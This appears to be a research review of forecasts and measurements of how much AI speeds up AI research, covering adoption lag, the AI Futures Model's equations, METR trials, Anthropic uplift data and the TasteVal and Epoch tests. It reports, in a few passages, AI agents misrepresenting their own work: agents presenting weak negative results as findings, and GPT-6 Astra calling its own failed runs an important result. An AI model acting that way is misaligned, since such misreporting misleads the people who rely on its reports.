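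All five agree that current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres and technology companies, and this precaution could itself add delay. For example, if a person had to approve every decision to stop a wasteful experiment, the superhuman coder in *AI 2027* would speed up research less. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that such approval slows work. They think requiring it for every action either becomes a formality or makes those who require it lose out to less careful competitors. They prefer audits, monitoring and limited access, which would slow a laboratory less.

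### Restatement and new evidence in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan restated the thesis in a May 2026 post. They still expect slow economic effects because firms have to build products, change how they work and deal with regulation. They exempt people who misuse AI, since attackers don't have to go through organisational adoption. By their reasoning, the delay depends on who uses the AI. An AI company falls somewhere between a hospital and a lone hacker, because it needs little outside approval but has to coordinate the work of thousands of people.

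One premise of the joint statement, that AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, has since weakened. Six months after the statement, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues wrote of mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. This does not undermine the argument about diffusion, which does not depend on AI being weak.

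Both also worked on an experiment directly relevant to laboratories. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The papers' human authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

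The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for model use. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

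Slow adoption could explain some of these failures. For example, better supporting software might keep an agent aware of its budget, but a company would need time to write it. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for agents, and saw nearly all the same failures. This suggests that the models lacked research taste. If so, laboratories could not yet have been slow to use it. The models did have the engineering ability, so a capability-to-speedup lag could already exist for engineering. The evidence is limited to two papers, and the people who graded them knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The models tested were from mid-2026, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

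### What lag the forecast implies

Kapoor and Narayanan give no equation relating AI capability to research speed. They don't estimate a progress multiplier, the share of research tasks that AI can do, or a date for automated research. Readers have to infer any lag in a laboratory from the paper's account of the economy.

Most of the reasons for decades of delay disappear without outside customers, regulators and other firms' private data. People still have to learn what the AI does reliably, and the company has to find a good way to organise around it. A few months seems enough for teams to learn a new tool. A delay of a year or more is plausible if the best arrangement is as hard to discover as the best layout for electric factories was, or if the company requires human approval at many points. But a better model may arrive before the company finishes adapting to the last one, and make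 some of that work unnecessary.

If automation is gradual, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, research would accelerate smoothly during such a lag rather than pause. Suppose the extra research speed that AI could provide doubles every year, and a laboratory always gets the extra speed that was possible two years earlier. It then gets a quarter of the extra speed available. When AI could make research three times as fast, the laboratory's research is only 1.5 times as fast. With a three-month lag, it would be about 2.7 times as fast. Someone who saw only the 1.5-fold speed could easily mistake the lag for a bottleneck.

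## The AI Futures Model of December 2025

A month after the joint statement, the AI Futures Project replaced both of the numerical forecasts behind *AI 2027* with a single model, the AI Futures Model. *AI 2027* relied on a guess at the progress multiplier for each milestone, while the new model calculates the multiplier continuously from the coding that AI can do, the company's computing power, and the research taste of its people and AIs. With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, almost five years later than in the old model. Most of the difference comes from how the forecasters convert capability into research progress, and none of it comes from an added adoption delay.

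### The time horizon an automated coder needs

As in Davidson's model, effective compute stands for capability, but the estimate of how much an automated coder needs comes from METR's time horizons. The forecasters work out how much effective compute corresponded to each past horizon, extend that relation, and find the effective compute at which the horizon would be long enough for an automated coder. The model uses time horizons only for this estimate. In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one of the forecasters says that an estimate based on the human brain could replace the time horizons.

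Nobody knows what horizon is long enough. Lifland's median estimate for the required horizon is about 125 years of human work, up from ten in *AI 2027*. One commenter called this complete overkill, because experiments and research taste would become the bottleneck long before then. Another of the model's authors agreed and uses a lower figure. A different commenter defended the long requirement as an allowance for the unwritten knowledge that real projects need. If so, the requirement could implicitly include some of the difficulty of adoption, much as Davidson's word "readily" does.

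As in *AI 2027*'s forecast, the required task length matters less than whether each doubling gets easier. Lifland's median assumption is now that each doubling needs 8% less growth in effective compute than the one before, so raising the requirement from ten years of work to 125 delays the forecast date by only about five months. Going from the 26 minutes of GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 125 years takes about 19 doublings, at 2,000 hours to a working year. If the first takes five and a half months, the 8% reductions bring the date forward by more than four years compared with doublings that all take that long. This calculation leaves out AI's help with research and slower growth in computing power.

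With Kokotajlo's settings, the model forecasts an automated coder in 2029. If successive doublings of the AI time horizon don't get easier, the date moves to 2034. If they also take only about four months each, as in recent data, the date is 2030.

The AI Futures Project's reply to titotal gives two arguments that successive doublings of an AI's time horizon get easier. The first is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. The second is that long tasks resemble each other more than short ones do. Going from a horizon of one minute to two depends on scattered pieces of specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 depends on planning, splitting up the work and noticing mistakes, which are much the same skills in every project.

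A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objected that both arguments concern how the horizon responds to effective compute and don't establish how much effective compute it takes to automate coding. Suppose a forecaster expects an automated coder at a certain level of effective compute, and expects the horizon to be one year by then. If the horizon grows faster than expected, it will reach one year sooner, but this could mean that an automated coder needs a longer horizon than the forecaster thought. One author replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace coders. That would be convincing if anyone could measure such a horizon, but METR's tasks take people at most 30 hours, so horizons of years refer to an imagined extension of the test.

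### From automated tasks to research progress

Once the model has the requirement for an automated coder, it fits an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve reaches 100% at that requirement, and the forecasters choose its steepness to match their estimate of today's coding uplift. A reader's summary in the same discussion, which one of the authors checked and commented on, gives the equations for the remaining steps. The work done on each coding task is

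G = H + η · C

where H is the human labour on that task, C is the computing power spent on AI coders for it, and η is how much work the AI gets from each unit of computing power. Until effective compute reaches the level that the task requires, η is zero. After that, it rises as effective compute grows. Total coding labour is then

L = (average of G^(−2) over all tasks)^(−1/2)

The exponent makes tasks poor substitutes for each other, so even a few that AI can't do limit how much L can rise. If AI does a share f of the tasks at almost no cost and people divide their labor among the rest, L rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f)^1.5. Davidson's formula for research tasks has the same form, with an exponent of 3.

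Extra coders get in each other's way, so the model takes the square root of L as the speed of coding. It combines this with computing power to give the rate at which the company gets through experiments:

X = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · (√L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, because doubling the chips less than doubles their value, and ρ is about −0.155. The weight α determines how large a speedup unlimited coding labour could produce with today's chips. The forecasters' 90% range for that speedup is twofold to 201-fold. The table uses the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, about 20, and keeps computing power fixed.

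| Share of coding tasks automated | Most coding labour, compared with none automated | Speed of coding | Rate of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 32 times | 5.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 1,000 times | 32 times | 2.9 times |

Even when AI can do 90% of coding tasks, the company runs less than twice as many experiments. Unlimited coding labour would eventually allow 20 times as many, but the number approaches that limit extremely slowly.

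Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. The model assumes that the best researcher in a thousand learns 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median one. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AIs replace every researcher whose taste is worse than theirs. At first this replaces only the researchers with the worst taste, so average taste hardly improves. Later everyone relies on the AI's taste, so average taste improves as fast as the AI's.

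Multiplying taste by the rate of experiments gives research effort, R, which improves software according to

growth rate of S = R / S^β

where S is software efficiency and β expresses how much harder improvements become to find. Better software raises effective compute, so AI can do more coding tasks and has better taste, and the calculation starts again. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameters rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

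### Where the five years come from

With Lifland's median settings and the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, *AI 2027*'s time-horizon method put the superhuman coder in January 2027. (The published median was later, August 2027, because the simulations also included cases in which the doublings don't get easier.) The AI Futures Project attributes the later forecast of December 2031 to four changes.

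| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| The company's chips and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

One of the two causes of the two-year difference in the first row is that *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder. About half of the resulting difference comes from correcting the interpolation error that titotal found, and the other half comes from replacing an optimistic choice of interpolation with the calculation above.

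The second cause is that the old timelines model did not properly allow for diminishing returns. It assumed, without the forecasters realising it, that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. Suppose that without AI, software efficiency would triple every year because the company keeps adding people and chips, and that AI then permanently doubles research effort. Under the old assumption, the company gains an extra year's worth of ordinary progress every year. Under the new formula, with Lifland's β of 0.315, it gains about nine months' worth in the first year and 1.7 years' worth in the first five, and it never gets more than two years ahead.

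New observations explain little of the five-year shift in the forecast. The forecasters attribute 0.6 years of it to time horizons at 80% success growing more slowly than they had expected. The first two rows of the table account for three years, and both reflect changes in how the same process was modelled. Someone who knew in April 2025 exactly what AI could do at every later date could still have been years wrong about the speed of research.

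Corrections to the old model had already accounted for part of the shift to later dates. According to the AI Futures Project's reply, fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the old model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The forecasters' expectations changed less than the model did. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes newspapers for comparing 2027, the year the forecasters had thought most likely, with the new model's result for median parameters, which is a different kind of number. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks went from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January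 2035. Kokotajlo's expectations soon moved back toward earlier dates. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the automated coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### A slower takeoff

The new model also makes the median takeoff slower, although it gives a 38% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence is at least as fast as *AI 2027*'s median. After AI has automated all AI research, better taste leads to better software, and better software to better taste. If nothing else improves, the time AI needs to double its research uplift changes each time by a factor of

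2^(β/m − 1)

where m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Progress accelerates if m is larger than β. Lifland's medians are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In *AI 2027*, each took about 30% less time. The new estimate of m comes from how quickly AIs have moved through the range of human ability on other measures, and it is uncertain enough that progress accelerates in 38% of the simulations.

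Growth in computing power also affects takeoff, so a later start can make takeoff longer. One commenter noticed that changing the time-horizon settings, which should affect only the date of the automated coder, also changed the time from there to superintelligence. One author tested this by delaying the automated coder to between 2038 and 2040 in three different ways. Each time, takeoff lasted about four years, compared with 2.7 years in a run with an earlier start. The author attributes this mainly to slower growth in the supply of chips by then. Slow adoption that delays the automated coder could therefore also lengthen the takeoff that follows. Kokotajlo is unsure about this feature of the model, and partly expects a late takeoff to be extremely fast because so many chips will have accumulated.

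### No delay for adoption

None of these equations includes the time a company takes to adopt an AI. AI coders contribute to a task as soon as effective compute reaches the required level. The model always divides people and AI coders optimally among tasks, so a programmer whose task AI takes over starts on another immediately. Researchers stop choosing experiments as soon as the AI has better taste than they do.

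The AI's efficiency at a task, η, depends on effective compute, not on how long a company has had the AI, so its growth doesn't represent the company learning to use the AI. If capabilities stopped improving for two years, the AI coders in the model would be exactly as useful at the end as at the beginning, whereas people in a real company would find better ways to use them. One author says in the discussion that a model of how programmers delegate work to AI and review the results would be more accurate, but that the team didn't finish one in time.

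The definition of the automated coder includes one kind of delay, because the AI must replace the company's coders using only 5% of the company's computing power. A commenter imagined an AI that could do this in 2031 but would be too expensive to use until 2035. An author replied that the model would date the automated coder to 2035 and treat the earlier system as a very expensive equivalent, so the wait for lower prices comes before the milestone. Two later milestones, AI that matches top experts and superintelligence, include some time for preparation. Each must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if given a large company's resources and "three months to prep". That allows for a short necessary lag in the wider economy, but it adds no delay before the AI company's own research speeds up.

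Lifland's stated adjustments to the model's results also leave out adoption. Lifland moves the median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model may contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data could slow progress. The allowance for unknown mistakes might cover slow adoption, but it also has to cover everything else the forecasters have overlooked. Lifland shortens the takeoff forecast, raising the chance of a takeoff of less than three years from 43% to 60%, partly because a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer chips. As in *AI 2027*, the forecast includes the benefit of reorganising research but not the time it takes.

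It was unclear whether the December forecasts allowed for deliberate delay. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, says the supplementary material had implied that the forecasts were adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, while some forecasters assumed they were not. Readers therefore can't assume that the published dates include the actual lag.

Leaving out the lag matters less in the years before the automated coder, because AI helps less then. One author puts the current progress multiplier at 1.1, so getting that speedup a year late would set a company back only about a month. Diminishing returns shrink the setback further. In the earlier example, a company that gets its twofold speedup a year late is nine months' worth of ordinary progress behind when the year ends. Four years later it is only about six weeks' worth behind, because it can still make the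 easier improvements that a faster company would already have used up. But this assumes the speedup stays at two. When better AI brings a larger speedup, the late company also has worse AI to work with and may not catch up.

### Why Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate coding uplift

Kokotajlo considers METR's series the best single source of evidence, but is uneasy about relying on it so heavily. The people METR timed on longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on short ones. The method for fitting the results can also give an AI a shorter horizon when it improves at tasks of a certain length. Kokotajlo doubts that either problem matters much in practice. A more serious problem is that longer tasks cost far more to create and to test on people. In December 2025, Kokotajlo feared that METR would have largely stopped measuring horizons by 2027, just when forecasters would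 need to know whether they were rising rapidly.

Horizons have grown faster since 2024, possibly because doublings are starting to get easier. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely that companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from the results of its attempts. They can't keep expanding it that fast once it takes up most of their training compute, so growth in horizons should slow again.

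Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate coding uplift. If researchers had measured it well every six months for several years, forecasters could estimate when AI would make every engineer ten times as fast, without deciding whether that takes a time horizon of a month or a century. They would still need to convert faster coding into faster research. Kokotajlo guesses that AIs able to speed up coding 10 or 100 times will also have started to improve research taste noticeably. In the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings, coding becomes ten times faster in May 2030, when AIs have about the same research taste as the median researcher at an AI company.

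METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) similarly suggests that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine how quickly automation proceeds, and that even rough estimates of uplift could narrow the range of possible speeds much more. Because the simpler model does not separate coding from research taste, METR offers it as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of the takeoff afterwards.

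Coding uplift also makes the lag easier to account for. A time horizon measures what an AI can do when METR tests it, whether or not any company has put it to work. An uplift study measures how much AI speeds up engineers, given the tools and habits they have at the time. If a company takes six months to learn to use a new model, the measured uplift will rise six months late, and a forecast that extends the measurements will include that delay without a separate estimate. The forecast would still go wrong if the delay became longer or shorter, for example because AI began to help companies adopt it.

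## What measured speedups say about the delay

Comparing measured coding uplift with benchmark scores can help show how far research speed trails AI capability, because slow adoption lowers uplift but doesn't affect benchmark scores. But uplift is hard to measure well, and delay is only one possible cause of the gap between the two.

### Trials with and without AI

METR has run two randomised trials with open-source developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the first, in which 16 developers with moderate experience of AI tools completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor Pro.

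Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In terms of coding uplift, the developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but they were working 0.84 times as fast.

On METR's benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take people 15 minutes, yet experienced developers lost time by using it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain this, including the size of the projects, their quality standards and the developers' practice with AI. The correct explanation matters a good deal for forecasts. If the developers lacked practice, the speedup was only delayed. If the AI could not meet the standards of a large, mature project, it lacked an ability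 that the benchmark doesn't test, and practice would not have helped much.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported results for 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. For the ten returning developers, AI cut the time per task by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new ones, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These figures correspond to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include no effect.

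METR considers both estimates too low, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI tended to be missing from the trial. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, though lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

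This kind of selection can hide much of the speedup. Suppose the tasks that developers don't submit would take up a fifth of their working time without AI, and AI makes those tasks ten times faster. If AI cuts the time for everything else by 4%, it cuts total time by 21%, and the true uplift is 1.27 instead of 1.04. Among the tasks that developers did submit, the gains were small even where developers expected large ones. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

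The returning developers' results are the closest the trial comes to evidence of a delay. AI slowed the original group down in early 2025 and probably sped up its returning members by the end of the year. But the models had improved over those months, and the developers had presumably become more skilled at using them, so the trial cannot separate the two effects. The new recruits gained less, as one would expect if practice matters, but they also worked on smaller and less mature projects. The intervals for the two groups overlap so widely that the difference may be due to chance.

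### What companies report

In Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, the typical estimate of AI's uplift rose from about 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to spring 2026. Developers in METR's study also believed their uplift was about 1.25x, when it was really 0.84x. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor in the later survey, their real uplift was about 2.7x. Their overconfidence may have grown between surveys, but the growth would have to be extreme to explain the whole rise.

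It is also unclear what people have in mind when they estimate their speedup. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median answers were that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and many of those tasks aren't worth much. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

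Epoch AI ran into the same problem when it studied people who contribute to Codex. It had language models estimate how long an engineer without AI would need to produce each contributor's daily output. Epoch AI treats the implied uplift as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

Anthropic's figures for merged code don't rely on self-reports, but they count lines, and AI may use more lines than a person for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes the middle of that range, 1.83, as a rough correction, and also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. The last row of the table applies Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 to the row above to convert researchers' output into the speed of the company's research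 and development.

| Second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021–2024 | Lines at face value | If AI code is 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor | 8 | 4.4 |
| Output of a researcher | 2.3 to 2.7 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Speed of research and development | 1.6 to 1.7 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

Greenblatt's private estimate is that AI multiplies research labour by 1.7, which gives a speedup of about 1.3 with the same exponent. All these results are consistent with Anthropic's April 2026 system card for the model Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes. Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was "well short" of a sustained doubling of its rate of AI progress, and that it was more in engineering than in research judgement. With Greenblatt's exponent, a doubling would require each researcher to get about 3.5 times as much done.

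The drop from 8 to 1.7 comes from bottlenecks, not delay, and would exist even if everyone at Anthropic had adopted every model perfectly on its first day. A forecaster who took the eightfold figure as what AI can do for research and 1.7 as what it has done so far would mistake the effect of bottlenecks for a lag.

The quarterly figures for code give some information about the lag in coding. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's contributors merged 2.5 times as much code as in 2021–2024. They merged 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times as much in the second. Kwa thinks they probably had Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in the first of these three quarters and Mythos Preview in the next. Mythos Preview may have raised output as soon as it arrived, but the jump could also be a late effect of Opus 4.5. The programmer Simon Willison, who is outside the company, recalls a similar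 delay in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026). He writes that Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, that many people spent December tinkering with it and similar tools, and that by January they were ready to use them for real work.

On either reading, a new model affected the amount of code within about a quarter. The further rise to 8 might have come from people getting better at using Mythos Preview or from a newer internal model. None of this applies to research judgement, where Anthropic reported little acceleration.

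### Choosing experiments

Research judgement has since improved quickly, at least the part that researchers have managed to test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measures how well an AI chooses experiments and learns from the results. To separate this from coding ability, the test has the model describe each experiment in words, and a second AI, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip, within 120 hours overall.

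For comparison, they recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task with the same coding AI and the same budget, after several paid hours of reading about the subject. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. The main result is a compute multiplier,

multiplier = C_expert / C_model

where each C is the computing time needed to reach a given score, namely the lower of the two final scores. A model that needs 20 hours to get as far as the expert got in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

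Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before then, it doubled every 14 months. The average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

If a laboratory's progress depended entirely on experiments like these, run one after another, handing them over to Opus 5.5 would make that progress 2.3 times as fast. No company has reported a gain like that. The details of Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that slow adoption explains at most part of the difference, though the model is new and researchers may be reluctant to let an AI decide what to run next.

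One reason is that models have become faster at reaching an expert's score but have improved much more slowly at going beyond it. Regardless of computing time used, models' final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. A laboratory that wanted a better result, not just the same result sooner, would gain less than the multiplier suggests.

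Most research also lacks a clear score to aim at. Jaffe and Sherburn built versions of four tasks in which the model was told that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the people who set the human baseline could see their scores. But if multipliers also fall by about half in real laboratories, Opus 5.5 would be roughly level with a good human expert there, and handing over the experiments would save money more than time.

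Models also interpret their results less carefully than the best humans. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new ideas in the 540 AI submissions they classified, nor in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The human submissions contained none either, and 72% of them combined published methods. The lack of new ideas therefore doesn't put the models behind the experts on these tasks, though it may become a serious weakness if the easy improvements run out.

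The trend also helps explain the April 2026 system card. If the multiplier doubles every three months and was 2.3 in the autumn, it must have been below 1 in April. Public models were still worse than the experts at choosing experiments at that time, so one would expect even instant adoption to speed up only engineering.

### Work that someone has to accept

Benchmark scores can rise for a long time before anyone saves much work. Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each result against the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these criteria on average.

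According to Hong and colleagues, an employee who handed in work of this quality would have to revise it every time. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person has to catch a mistake like that before the result is useful.

Suppose a task takes ten hours by hand, and an AI's attempt needs two hours of checking and four of repairs. The AI saves four hours. Once its work is reliable enough to use without checking, it saves all ten, so most of the saving comes with the last improvement in quality. If the AI's score rose from 30% to 65% while the time saved barely changed, an observer might blame the staff for being slow to adopt it, even though they were right not to rely on it.

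Epoch AI's own behaviour supports this. When Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. The saving came soon after the AI was good enough, though this is one simple task in a small organisation that follows AI closely.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models. None met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Slow adoption can't explain that shortfall, because Epoch AI gave the work directly to the models. The tasks must require something the index doesn't capture.

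Part of the problem is that a single number averages over different skills. Lee breaks down the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering, 164 to 167. Yet the two models had tied on Epoch AI's tasks, so a separate score for each subject would not have predicted the results either.

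A test on paid freelance work gives much lower figures. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of projects on which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The projects range from architecture to data analysis. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the test first appeared, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Most of these projects are not research tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

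### Lag, missing ability or bottleneck

A lag or a lasting bottleneck can cause a gap between benchmark scores and research speed, but so can an AI that lacks an ability the benchmark doesn't test. In that case, only a better AI will close the gap.

The cause of a delay is easy to mistake from outside. When Opus 4.5 came out, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code was nine months old, and Willison was not using it every day because he had tried it and found that it needed correcting too often to save time. Opus 4.5 made it reliable enough, and he was using it regularly about six weeks later. The adoption lag was therefore about six weeks, although an outside observer might have counted nine months.

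The ability that models are most likely to lack in AI research at present is choosing which problems to work on, which TasteVal does not test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another human researcher. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but not the concrete approaches.

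Both tests count disagreement with people as failure, which would be unfair to an AI with better judgement than theirs. Still, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports similar results in political science. It compared models with a leading political scientist's published work and found that the newest models design better studies but mostly fail to pick better questions. If AI research is similar, a laboratory could let AI run all its experiments from the first day and still have to wait for people to decide what to investigate.

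The clearest way to tell the three causes apart would be to measure the speedup from one model at release and again six months later, with the model unchanged. Repeating the measurement with a better model would then distinguish a missing ability from a bottleneck.

| Cause of the gap | Same model, six months later | Better model, once people are used to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | Speedup rises | Speedup rises further only if the model adds something new |
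| Missing ability | Little change | Speedup rises if the model has the ability |
| Lasting bottleneck | Little change | Little change |

If a team works 1.5 times as fast with a model in its first week and twice as fast with the same model after six months, the team's adoption lag has shrunk. A test of this lag should let the team improve its tools between measurements, because building tools is part of adoption. It should also keep the type of work the same. People tend to give an AI harder tasks as they come to trust it, which could make the measured speedup fall even while the AI becomes more useful to them.

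None of the measurements above does this. METR's two trials and Anthropic's surveys all took place while the models were changing, and the published figures for Anthropic's code are broken down by quarter, not by model. An AI company could come much closer by using its own records, if they show who used which model for which work.

A few results do show gains from using an unchanged model better. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited between experiments, and its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, as much as new models add in 1.4 months on trend. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement, and total costs rose by 53%. The newer freelance results also came partly from better software around the models. A laboratory that discovers such a method months after getting a model could have used the model better from the start, so there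 was a lag, though a small one in this case.

Data on how researchers spend their time would help identify a bottleneck. In Kwa's calculations, the same eightfold increase in code is compatible with very different divisions of time. If other work holds research back, people leave coding to AI and turn to that work. With an elasticity σ of 0.5, coding would fall from half of their time to 17%, and each hour of it would have to produce 23 times as much code as before. If extra code can largely replace other work (σ = 2), coding would rise to 83% of their time, and each hour would produce only 4.8 times as much code. Anthropic could find out which case is closer to the truth by asking its researchers how they spent the past week. Kwa considers coding shares below 17% implausible. That would rule out the tightest bottlenecks between coding and the rest of research, but not a shortage of chips.

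Developers' refusal to work without AI makes a new trial harder, but not every stage of a trial measuring the lag needs a group without AI. METR is considering experiments with fixed tasks. It could repeat these with the same model and two groups of similar developers, one new to the model and one with six months' practice. The difference between the groups would show how much the practice helped. Developers who would turn down a trial without AI might well accept one with last year's model, and comparing that model with the newest would show how much of the improvement in benchmark scores carries over to their work.

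## The 2026 revision: forecasting from measured speedup

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply because METR had measured how much faster AI research was going at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

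### The measurement behind the November dates

METR's investigators had unusually deep access to Anthropic. They found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In a summary of their report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that they saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into an AI-driven speedup of 1.7. (If the 80% is a share on a logarithmic scale, AI's part is 2^0.8, or 1.74.)

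The 1.7 figure refers to AI progress as a whole, while the progress multiplier measures only software progress. If growth in computing power supplies half of overall progress, as the *AI 2027* forecasters assumed, and AI doesn't speed up that half, software must be improving 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI. Reaching that rate takes far more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

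In April, Anthropic described its acceleration as well short of a doubling. By early November it was telling investors that it might "imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this investigation, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. This was unlikely under the August version of the AI Futures Model, which even with Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 by November.

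Lifland and colleagues then dated the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
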